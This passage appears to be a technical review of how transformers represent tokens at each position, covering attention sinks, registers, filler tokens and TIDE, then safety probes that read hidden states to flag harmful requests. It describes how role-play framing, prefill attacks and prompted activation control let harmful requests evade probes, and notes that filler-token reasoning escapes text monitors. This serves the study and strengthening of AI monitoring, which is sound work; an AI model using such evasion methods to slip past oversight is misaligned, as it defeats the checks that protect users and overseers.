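Training a new model changes all its weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra slots. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. It identified a small set of neurons that write the large values into patches, and shifted that activity to an extra token that wasn't used in training. The modified models performed about as well as models with trained registers. This is better evidence that the model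 needs the large vector somewhere but not at a patch.

However, some overwritten patches store nothing useful. The undated article *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* zeroed out up to eight sink patches in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Classification accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% before. In DINOv2, the sinks were four corner patches in every image. Swapping the position vectors of corner and centre patches moved the sinks to the centre, so the patches had become sinks because of their position, not their content.

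### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that look the same in an attention diagram. A do-nothing sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal size, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink.

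For a do-nothing sink, the small value vector is a mathematical necessity. Suppose a head gives position $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and its output is no longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 10, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.63. The other positions share only 5% of the attention, which is too little to cancel the contribution of a longer vector.

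If broadcasting adds the same vector to every position, the differences between positions don't change. The receiving positions can therefore still represent their own patches, as the persistence assumption requires. Labeling a position by its input patch is misleading only for the position that sends the broadcast.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, with do-nothing sinks mostly in early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in deeper ones. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value vector had little effect on the final patch vectors, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector also disrupted them, but replacing it with one from a different image disrupted them much less. Broadcast sinks therefore send largely the same information for every image. This weakens the idea that they act as a memory for the current image,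 at least through the heads tested, although the patch vectors themselves may contain more about the image than those heads send.

In a DINOv2 model with registers, the registers received most of the sink attention and included sinks of both kinds. To see how registers affect the other positions, Fesser and colleagues trained image models from scratch on ImageNet, with three runs per variant, and fitted linear probes to the trained models. The ImageNet probe predicts the main object from the classification token. The ADE20K and VOC probes label regions from the patch vectors and are scored by how closely those regions overlap the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

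| Variant | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | VOC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.4% | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Four registers | 69.3% | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| A gate on each coordinate of the attention output | 69.5% | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Registers and gates | 69.4% | 0.200 | 0.522 |

Registers made no difference when the probe read the classification token, but they raised the overlap scores by 13–14% when it read the patches. We would expect this if registers had freed patches to represent their own part of the image. But the gates gave nearly the same improvement without adding any slots, so part of the benefit may come from letting attention heads do nothing rather than from the extra slots.

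Gates also had a side effect in a separate set of single runs, where do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none and broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The drop in do-nothing sinks depends on how a sink is defined, because the standard model had almost none under a stricter definition. The increase in broadcast sinks held under every definition tested.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why a negative result is hard to interpret. Fesser and colleagues gave a small model a separate channel for shared information that did not occupy any position. On a task that required broadcasting, the model kept using attention, and one position still received 91% of it. The broadcast moved to the new channel only when training penalised shared updates through attention, and the error barely changed. The channel could therefore have handled the broadcast from the start, but without the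 penalty, training did not push the model to use it.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports a similar partial result in FLUX.1, an image generator. The researchers trained one register with the rest of the model frozen. The strongest existing sink was then the most attended position in 12.44% of cases, down from 12.95%, so the register took over very little of the sink's role.

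Even where registers take over from the long patch vectors, they may not do quite the same job. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that features in registers correspond more closely to high-level visual concepts, while features in the long patch vectors tend to relate to structure or texture. A model trained with registers may therefore develop computations it would otherwise lack, so we can't credit all of the improvement at its patches to moving existing computations into registers.

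Models can also turn tokens already in the input into registers. Qwen-Image, an image generator from Alibaba, receives its prompt in a chat format, so the text ends with five formatting tokens. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the input vectors of these tokens over 100 prompts, then substituted the averages for the tokens' own vectors in 40 other prompts. The images usually kept the same object, so the tokens carry little information about the prompt when they enter the generator. In the second layer, however, they take up the object's identity from the image positions, and deeper layers read that identity from the tokens. On short prompts, the five tokens received 76% of the attention that image positions gave to the text. Labeling these positions by their input tokens, for example as "end of message",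 therefore becomes badly misleading after a few layers.

### Sink logits and gates in language models

In a language model, the first token already acts as a makeshift register that a head can attend to in order to output almost nothing. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is roughly $1 - a_{t1}$ times the attention-weighted average over the other positions, where $a_{t1}$ is the weight on position 1 and the other weights are rescaled to sum to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore describes this attention sink as an implicit gate.

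Several designs make this gate explicit. In 2023, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Miller proposed adding a constant to the denominator of the softmax so that a head's weights could all approach zero. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, uses a learned version with one number $b$, the sink logit, for each head:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

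*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention that goes to $b$ and doesn't rescale the rest. If all nine scores at position 9 of the Space Needle sentence are 0 and $b$ is 4.4, the weights on the tokens add up to only 0.1, so the head can output almost nothing without attending to "The".

Adding such a logit only partly removes the sink at the first token. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added one to every head of a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. In some heads, the logit took most of the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Predictions on a set of agent tasks did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the logit out of its final design.

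A sink logit has no value vector, so a head can use it to avoid adding anything, but not to add a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is why GPT-OSS still uses massive activations at the BOS token, which would supply something like a constant bias. In Fesser and colleagues' terms, the logit can replace a do-nothing sink but not a broadcast sink. This explanation remains a hypothesis, and it would also need to account for why the first token dominates in some heads and not in others.

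In Sun and colleagues' training runs, gates that depend on the hidden state removed sinks more thoroughly, without the surge in other sinks that gates caused in image models. This suggests that most sinks in those language models were of the do-nothing kind. The largest activations also shrank, which should let more information specific to the first token reach later layers. To confirm this, researchers would have to decode the first token with and without gates, because attention statistics alone don't measure how well a position represents its token.

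A more drastic change suggests that models mix positions much more than prediction requires. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every attention link an on-off switch, then trained existing models to use as few links as possible while keeping prediction error near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its error rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The average GPT-2 head then had far fewer than one active link per position, and could add exactly zero at positions where it had none.

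Much of the context mixing that attribution studies measure may therefore be unnecessary. The mixing may still affect the original models, because the retraining changed how the remaining links work. Having fewer links also doesn't necessarily mean better token labels, since the MLPs can overwrite a token on their own.

### Blank tokens as working space

Pause tokens and filler tokens are closer to registers in the full sense, because they give a language model extra positions where it can compute. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) summarises work by Goyal and colleagues, who introduced learned pause tokens to give the model more steps before it answers. Filler tokens need no special vocabulary and can be dots, spaces or a row of numbers.

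The evidence on whether extra tokens help has changed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recounts that pause tokens improved results when models were trained with them from pretraining on, but gave mixed results when added only in fine-tuning. In older commercial models, replacing written reasoning with dots brought no benefit. Greenblatt later found that recent models do benefit without special training. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

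In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding 128 spaces raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 40.6% to 44.5%, and adding 512 raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 65.0% to 67.5%. Qwen2.5-32B gained at most 0.3 points. Adding 2,048 spaces lowered accuracy sharply, to 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45.9% for Qwen2.5-32B.

A two-point gain on an exam could come from a change in format as easily as from extra computation, but a change in format is a less convincing explanation for the near-doubling on three-step questions. If the model does work through the intermediate facts at the filler positions, "dot" and "space" are very poor descriptions of what those positions represent. A safety monitor that reads only the text would also miss this reasoning, because the visible tokens are unrelated to it.

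The filler results support one half of the register argument, that models can use blank positions. They don't show the other half, that ordinary tokens keep their identity better when fillers are present. Testing that would require checking whether the model overwrites fewer ordinary positions when it has fillers.

### Which results carry over from images to text

The do-nothing role carries over well. Sinks with small value vectors occur in both kinds of model, and gates suppress them in both.

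Left-to-right language models can only partly copy image models' use of registers to store information about the whole input, because of the causal mask. A register at the start of a text can't receive information from the tokens after it, so it can broadcast a constant but can't summarise the text. A token that collects information has to come after the tokens it collects from. Filler tokens at the end of a prompt do, and so do the commas and full stops that hold sentiment. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, are closer to image models. Their sinks often fall on mask tokens or white space and move around, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives them a dedicated sink token.

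In image models, adding registers improves readings from ordinary positions. This result is the most relevant to the persistence assumption, but it may not transfer to language models. An image has many near-duplicate background patches that a model can overwrite with little loss, whereas a language model may need any earlier word again. Most language models also reserve a position for a BOS token, which already provides part of what registers do.

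### TIDE: supplying the token at every layer

A standard transformer looks up each token's embedding only once, at the input. In the Apple paper *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes two problems. Training seldom updates the embeddings of rare tokens, and similar tokens in similar contexts acquire hidden states that the model can hardly tell apart, a problem they call contextual collapse.

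TIDE adds $K$ new tables, each with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. At each layer, a small router looks at the hidden state and decides how to mix the $K$ vectors for the current token. The layer then adds the mixture to its usual output:

$$h^{l} = \tilde h^{l} + \text{MLP}(\tilde n^{l}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^{l} M_k(v).$$

Here $\tilde h^l$ is the hidden state after attention, $\tilde n^l$ is its normalised version, $M_k(v)$ is the vector for token $v$ in table $k$, and $\alpha_k^l$ is the weight from the router. The router can also assign weight to an empty option that adds nothing. At position 4 of the Space Needle sentence, every layer could receive the identity of the token "le" again.

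As evidence of collapse, Jaiswal and colleagues compared template sentences that differed only in one token, such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or two nearby years. In a standard model with 1 billion parameters, the average distance between the two hidden states stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. For numbers, it stayed fairly small even at the end.

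They then proved a bound on what an MLP can do with such a pair. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the hidden states of tokens $u$ and $v$, and let $L$ be the most by which the MLP can magnify a distance. If the ideal outputs for the two tokens are a distance $C$ apart, then the larger of the two errors is at least

$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}.$$

With $C = 10$, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the MLP must be wrong by at least 4 on one of the tokens, no matter how many neurons it has. A larger $L$ would remove the problem, but Jaiswal and colleagues argue that it would make training unstable and amplify irrelevant differences too.

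### Close together or lost

The bound is correct, but it is useful only if $L\delta$ is small compared with $C$, and the raw distances don't show that. The input to an MLP is normalised, which in a model with 2,048 coordinates stretches a vector of length 1 to a length of about 45, so a difference of 0.1 between two such vectors can become about 4.5. The distances would be more informative as a fraction of the vectors' length, or compared with the distance between unrelated tokens. Hidden states also tend to grow with depth, which could account for some of the increase in the last layers.

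Measurements by Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the difference between two words survives the middle layers, although they also say that once these layers erase the difference between two tokens, it is lost for good. The difference between words is clear in the last layers, and because of the causal mask, no other position could have restored it. It must therefore have been present at that position throughout, even where the distance looked negligible.

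Nikolaou and colleagues' collision tests suggest the same thing, since even the closest vectors they found remained distinct. Trained decoders also identify the input token very accurately in the earliest layers, which are among the layers where TIDE's word pairs look collapsed. Two vectors can be close together and still easy to separate if the small difference between them is consistent.

But the results for these decoders are averages over many tokens, and a decoder could do well overall while confusing 1847 with 1849. Training a classifier at every layer to distinguish the members of TIDE's pairs would allow a direct comparison of the two sets of results, but neither includes this experiment. If the classifier succeeded in the middle layers, "collapse" would mean only that the tokens' representations are close, as expected when the model uses the tokens in almost the same way.

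### What TIDE's gains imply about ordinary models

TIDE does improve performance. With eight tables, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 59.7 to 60.7 at 750 million parameters, from 61.4 to 63.0 at 1 billion, and from 67.2 to 68.3 at 3 billion. With 24 tables, the 1-billion-parameter model reached 63.7. The paper's introduction describes gains from 350 million to 1 billion parameters, but the benchmark results cover 750 million to 3 billion.

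The tables add a lot of capacity, so the gains don't by themselves show that ordinary models perform worse because they lose track of their tokens. Eight tables with 128,256 entries of 2,048 numbers each contain about 2.1 billion parameters, twice as many as the model they are attached to. Looking up entries adds little time (the time per generated token rises from 11.1 to 12.7 milliseconds), but the tables can still store facts about individual tokens. A fair control would place the same tables at the input only. If that model improved as much, the gains would not be evidence that deeper layers lose information about the tokens.

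The gains are also larger for rare tokens, as we would expect if TIDE helps with the other problem, rare tokens being poorly learned. With eight tables, TIDE reduced the prediction error by 9.0% for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 2.4% for the most common tenth. In the last layer, the router gave 89% of its weight to the empty option, which adds no token information, for the most common tokens, such as "of" and "in", and 53% for the rarest.

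Jaiswal and colleagues also switched off the added vector at one layer at a time in the model with 24 tables. Removing it at the first layer made the model stop working, and removing it at the second raised perplexity by 8–13%. The increase was under about 2% for any single layer from 4 to 12, then rose to a smaller peak at layer 13. They conclude that information about the token from the early layers persists for several layers before it has to be added again. Neighbouring layers could also have compensated for the missing vector, so the test doesn't show how long the information from one layer's vector would last. Their interpretation still supports persistence through part of the middle of the network, and fits poorly with the claim that ordinary models lose the token there.

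TIDE's gains may be compatible with those Lys and colleagues got by weakening the residual connection. Their learned gate reduced what the last layer received through that connection, and TIDE's router adds very little at that layer for common tokens. Both designs give the model more control over how much token information reaches a given layer. An ordinary transformer can control this only through its attention and MLP outputs.

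TIDE makes it somewhat more reliable to label a position by its input token. Each layer can add a term that depends on the token and, through the router, on context, so the token is likely to remain readable at its own position. Researchers would still have to check each layer, since the router can turn the term off and the rest of the vector may represent something unrelated.

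## Tests of safety probes at different token positions

Several AI companies use probes to check for dangerous requests while a model runs. A probe can score the hidden state at every position, but the monitor must make a single decision, such as whether to stop the reply. Useful information is often found at positions whose tokens have little to do with it, so a monitor that uses scores from the wrong positions can miss a harmful request.

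### Combining many scores into one decision

A linear probe gives position $t$ the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the simplest ways to combine the scores are to take the last one, the mean or the maximum:

$$S_{\text{last}} = s_T, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t.$$

A sliding window averages the latest $M$ scores at each position, and the monitor then takes the highest average. Attention pooling learns which positions to weight, using a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$ that stay the same for every text:

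$$S_{\text{window}} = \max_{t \ge M} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}, \qquad S_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, (v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot h_j}}.$$

Suppose a six-token text has a harmful request at positions 3 and 4 and token scores of −2, −1, 3, 2, −1, −3. A harmless text has one alarming word at position 3 and token scores of −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −3. The monitor flags any total above 0. For attention pooling, assume $v \cdot h_t$ equals $s_t$, and $q \cdot h_t$ is 2 where the score is positive and 0 elsewhere.

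| Pooling rule | Harmful request | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Mean | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Best window of three tokens | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Attention | 1.59 | 0.90 |

Only the window classifies both texts correctly at this threshold. Attention pooling would also do so with a threshold of 1, and the mean would with a threshold of −1. No threshold can separate the two texts using the last token or the maximum, because each of these methods gives both texts the same total.

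Length causes further trouble. If 94 harmless tokens with a score of −2 surround the request, its mean falls to −1.9, below that of the harmless text. The maximum has the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, the monitor would flag 63% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens. (Neighbouring scores are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.)

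The last-token rule is the only one that leaves the pooling to the language model.

### What laboratories have published about their probes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run a probe first and then a classifier that needs more computation, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). Probes are attractive because they need little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation.

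*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's later design, a linear probe with a window of 16 tokens. Its training labels apply to a whole exchange and don't specify which tokens are harmful, so the training loss gives the most weight to the windows that currently score highest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \ell(\bar s_t, y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar s_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar s_j/\tau}}.$$

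Here $\bar s_t$ is the window average, $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\tau$ sets how strongly the windows with the highest averages dominate. On exchanges about weapons of mass destruction, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 combined with a small external classifier could resist attacks better than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The probe's errors and the classifier's were also more independent of each other than the errors of two external classifiers.

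In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues present a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and compare its design with those of other developers' probes. These include Google's, from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and OpenAI's, from a November 2026 post by Makelov and colleagues.

| Developer | Score at each token | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
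|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Moving average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Attention within windows, then the maximum | A whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | A recurrent memory, updated at each token | One request, action or explanation |

All four designs use many token positions, unlike the early detector in Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, which used final tokens. A monitor that has to react mid-reply can't wait for the last token.

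Beam's probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in held-out conversations, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated share that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had not been trying to fool the probe. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, when prompted to, can control their activations well enough to evade simple probes.

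### Doda's test of final-token probes

Many research systems still read only the last token of the prompt, because this requires only one hidden state and gives an answer before the model writes anything. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct. Its probes followed SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe on the last prompt token to decide whether to activate a second component that handles refusals. Each probe compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the prompt. All the training prompts were plain, either harmful or harmless.

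Doda took harmful requests that were not in the probes' training data and placed them inside misleading framing, such as role play or instructions that disguise the purpose, to produce 900 framed prompts. Doda measured the false-positive rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects.

| Share that the probe flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
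| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Framed harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more framed requests but flag even more harmless prompts. Enlarging the probe from 64 numbers to 1,024 did not solve the problem either. It raised detection of framed requests from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed it in Mistral and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. The probes detected at least 96% of plain requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests were not the main difficulty.

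Doda then examined the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed prompt. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in the 64-dimensional space that the probe can read. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6% there, while the difference between harmful and harmless training prompts had 9.0% in Llama and over 12% in the other two models. The missed prompts did differ from harmless ones at the final token, but mostly in directions that the probe could barely detect.

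Doda ran the same probes at every position to test whether they could detect the harm earlier. An exact search for the original request's tokens found the request in 87 of the 250 missed prompts for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all of these prompts, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. The highest score there was typically 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo3, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the final token.

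Doda interprets this as unsafe evidence that was visible at the request but no longer visible at the end. The high scores are weak evidence for that, because the probes were trained only on final tokens. Their training data included no ordinary mid-prompt words labelled harmless, so a mid-prompt word could score high for reasons unrelated to harm.

Taking the maximum score over positions flagged all the framed requests, but also all the XSTest prompts. In Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as at the harmful requests. A fair test would compare harmful requests with harmless passages of the same length in similar framing, but the study did not do this. The search also excluded every prompt whose framing changed the request's tokens, and these made up 45% to 65% of the misses.

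### A model of the whole sequence

Doda had more success with a detector that used the sequence of hidden states directly, without the probe's scores. It reduces each hidden state in the user's message to 64 coordinates, then compares two hidden Markov models, one fitted to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. Each assumes that the text moves between two unobserved states, and that each state produces vectors from its own bell-shaped distribution. Let $P_H$ and $P_B$ be the probability densities that the harmful and the harmless model assign to the sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$. The score is the logarithm of their ratio, divided by the length of the sequence:

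$$S_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log \frac{P_H(z_1, \dots, z_T)}{P_B(z_1, \dots, z_T)}.$$

With a threshold chosen on the plain training prompts, this method caught 236 of the 250 requests the final-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It detected at least 97% of all framed requests in each model. It flagged 9.5% of XSTest prompts in Llama, 15.0% in Mistral and 6.0% in OLMo3, fewer than the final-token probe did.

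The result suggests that reading all the positions helps, but the order of the vectors may not matter. Unlike the probes, the sequence models learned from hidden states at every position, which could account for much of the gain. Shuffling the positions, or training an ordinary probe on all of them, would show whether the order also contributes.

The detector may also have responded to the framing rather than to the harmful requests. All the framed prompts contained harmful requests, and none of the harmless test prompts had framing, so a detector that reacted only to the framing would have got the same score. Harmless requests inside the same framing would test this. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests with controlled prompt length and adaptive attacks to future work.

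### Where harmfulness and refusal are readable

Chat software places formatting tokens around a user's message, so the last token of a prompt is usually a marker after the user's last word. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two positions. The model can use the whole request at both, so any difference between them comes from how it processes the request.

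Zhao and colleagues first examined how hidden states grouped for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then added harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last formatting token, these exceptions grouped by the model's behaviour, so an accepted harmful request lay among the accepted harmless ones. At the user's last word, requests grouped by whether they were harmful. None of the neighbouring positions they checked showed this grouping by harmfulness.

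This could explain Doda's misses. If a model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, a probe at the final marker can do well in training by detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then miss a framed request that the model is about to accept, and flag a harmless one that the model is about to refuse. Doda did not test this explanation, but recording whether the model refused each prompt would be enough to test it.

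Zhao and colleagues supported the distinction with an intervention in which they asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding a vector for harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding a vector for refusal mostly left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is an ordinary answer to that question and also counted as a refusal word. When a reader raised this, the researchers replied that the refusal vector may elicit certain words rather than a decision to decline.

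A detector based on the harmfulness groups reached 75% accuracy on persuasive attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. For some attacks, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the model starts to write, which is less encouraging for such detectors. It proposes training that ties the two signals together at positions in the prompt and the response.

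### Reading from an inserted token

The same issue arises during a reply. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that prefilling 25 harmful tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%.

To fix this, they insert the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply and probe the hidden state there. They trained a linear classifier on 600,000 samples taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless replies. It was over 99.5% accurate at the inserted tokens in many model families. Classifiers were consistently and substantially worse at the last token the model had written.

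An inserted assistant marker gave a much stronger signal than an inserted newline. Both are the same in every text, so their hidden states vary only with the context, whereas the last written token could be any word. That consistency is an advantage over the last written token, but it doesn't explain why the marker did better than the newline. The role word "assistant" often worked best. Training had taught the models to start refusals after the marker's tokens, which makes them a natural place for information about harm to gather.

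There is also causal evidence that the model can use the information that gathers at these tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the same tokens and let the model continue, it often refused. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The probe stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This probe can work only if the persistence assumption is incomplete, because the monitor needs information from the hidden state that the token's name, "assistant", doesn't include.

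Harmful and harmless cases were still mixed together immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate as the reply grew. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt classifies each case without the extra evidence from the reply.

### Keywords and evidence spread over a text

Reading every position also raises false alarms, because harmless discussions of chemistry or biology contain many of the same technical terms as harmful ones. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that pooling rules close to a maximum lead probes to rely on such keywords. Earlier probes had continued to raise false alarms even though their training data included many harmless technical conversations.

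He and colleagues kept Anthropic's 16-token window but replaced its weighting with the average of the $K$ highest windows:

$$S_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar s_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the positions of those windows and $K$ was 8. They also added a penalty during training that discourages isolated peaks in harmless conversations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar s_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar s_t/\tau_s).$$

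Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, $\tau_s$ is a constant, and $\mu$ is the average window score weighted by $p_t$. They left the penalty out for harmful conversations, where the evidence can legitimately come from separate places, and including it made detection worse.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the method improved the detection rate for harmful ones by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes. The improvement was largest on long technical conversations. On shorter, more general high-stakes texts, the method beat the Anthropic-style probe by at most 1.1 points on the paper's main measure, and it sometimes did slightly worse than the best alternative.

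The cause of the gain is less certain than the gain itself. Each token belongs to 16 overlapping windows, so one extreme keyword can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. The rule therefore does not strictly require evidence from several places. Averaging over 16 tokens limits the effect of such a keyword, but the existing probe already did that, so much of the improvement may come from changes in what the probe learned during training.

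Basing the decision on more tokens is not always better. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared three pooling rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained logistic-regression probes, which learn a boundary between two classes, and difference-of-means probes, which use the direction from one class average to the other. Attention pooling was available only with logistic regression. The next table gives AUROC on data that differed from the training set.

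| Behaviour | Best probe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | Mean pooling, 0.774 | Last-token probes, 0.686 and 0.687 |
| Deception, two sets combined | Mean pooling, 0.722 | Last-token probes, 0.571 and 0.696 |
| Flattering agreement with the user | Last token, 0.879 | Both mean-pooled probes ranked last |

Evidence that a situation is high-stakes is spread over the whole text, which suits mean pooling. The replies in the agreement data followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, so averaging diluted the evidence with identical text. Attention pooling remained competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the decisive word. The ranking is weak evidence about flattery outside such templates. Bajwa and Poesio also did not check whether their probes could distinguish false agreement from honest agreement,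 where the reply repeats the user's claim because it is true.

Whether formatting tokens are useful to a probe depends on the pooling rule. Bajwa and Poesio removed them from the high-stakes data because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, were the same in both classes and weakened the average. Removing them is sensible when a probe averages over tokens, but Zhang and colleagues got their best results from this kind of token. This suggests that excluding a token because it never varies can discard an informative hidden state.

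Token position also affects probes for other properties. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) used probes to predict whether a model had taken a name from the prompt or from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best probe scored 0.922 at the first generated token and 0.955 at the last token of the name, where 1 is perfect.

### A good probe score without a causal effect, and the reverse

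A probe learns which hidden states go together with an outcome, but people often want to know how the outcome would change if they removed a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a feature's association with an outcome can differ from the effect of removing it. One of their results concerns the readout position.

Consider an SAE feature that is active with strength $z_t$ at position $t$, and suppose that someone deletes it everywhere. Let $g_t$ be the rate at which the model's output changes when the hidden state at position $t$ moves along the feature's direction. To a first approximation, the average effect of deleting the feature is

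$$\alpha = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t z_t\, g_t\right].$$

A linear probe on the final position, with coefficient $\beta$, implies a change of

$$\rho = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}[z_T].$$

If the feature is never active at the final position, $\rho$ is zero regardless of the feature's activity at other positions. In a prompt where the feature has a strength of 3 at position 4 and the slope there is 0.2, deleting it lowers the output by about 0.6, but the probe predicts no change.

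Guo and colleagues selected features by how they varied with the output on tasks such as naming capitals, in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, 29% to 37% of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect but an implied change of about zero. Almost all of these features were never active at the final position. In Llama, the share was 4% (one of 23 cases).

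Reading more positions removed most of this blindness but still produced overestimates. Probe coefficients also overestimated the effects of interventions at the final position itself, where the estimated effect of adding a feature's direction was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the coefficient implied. A feature can vary with an outcome because both depend on something else in the text, in which case changing the feature alone has little effect on the outcome. The estimates based on $g_t$ closely matched the real effects of small interventions.

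These tasks had nothing to do with safety, but the algebra applies to any linear probe on one position. If such a probe detects deception, its coefficients can't be used to predict the effect of removing a feature earlier in the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio's results are consistent with this. The best detector was not the most effective steering direction for any of their three behaviours, though they did not steer with last-token directions.

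### What a per-token heat map supports

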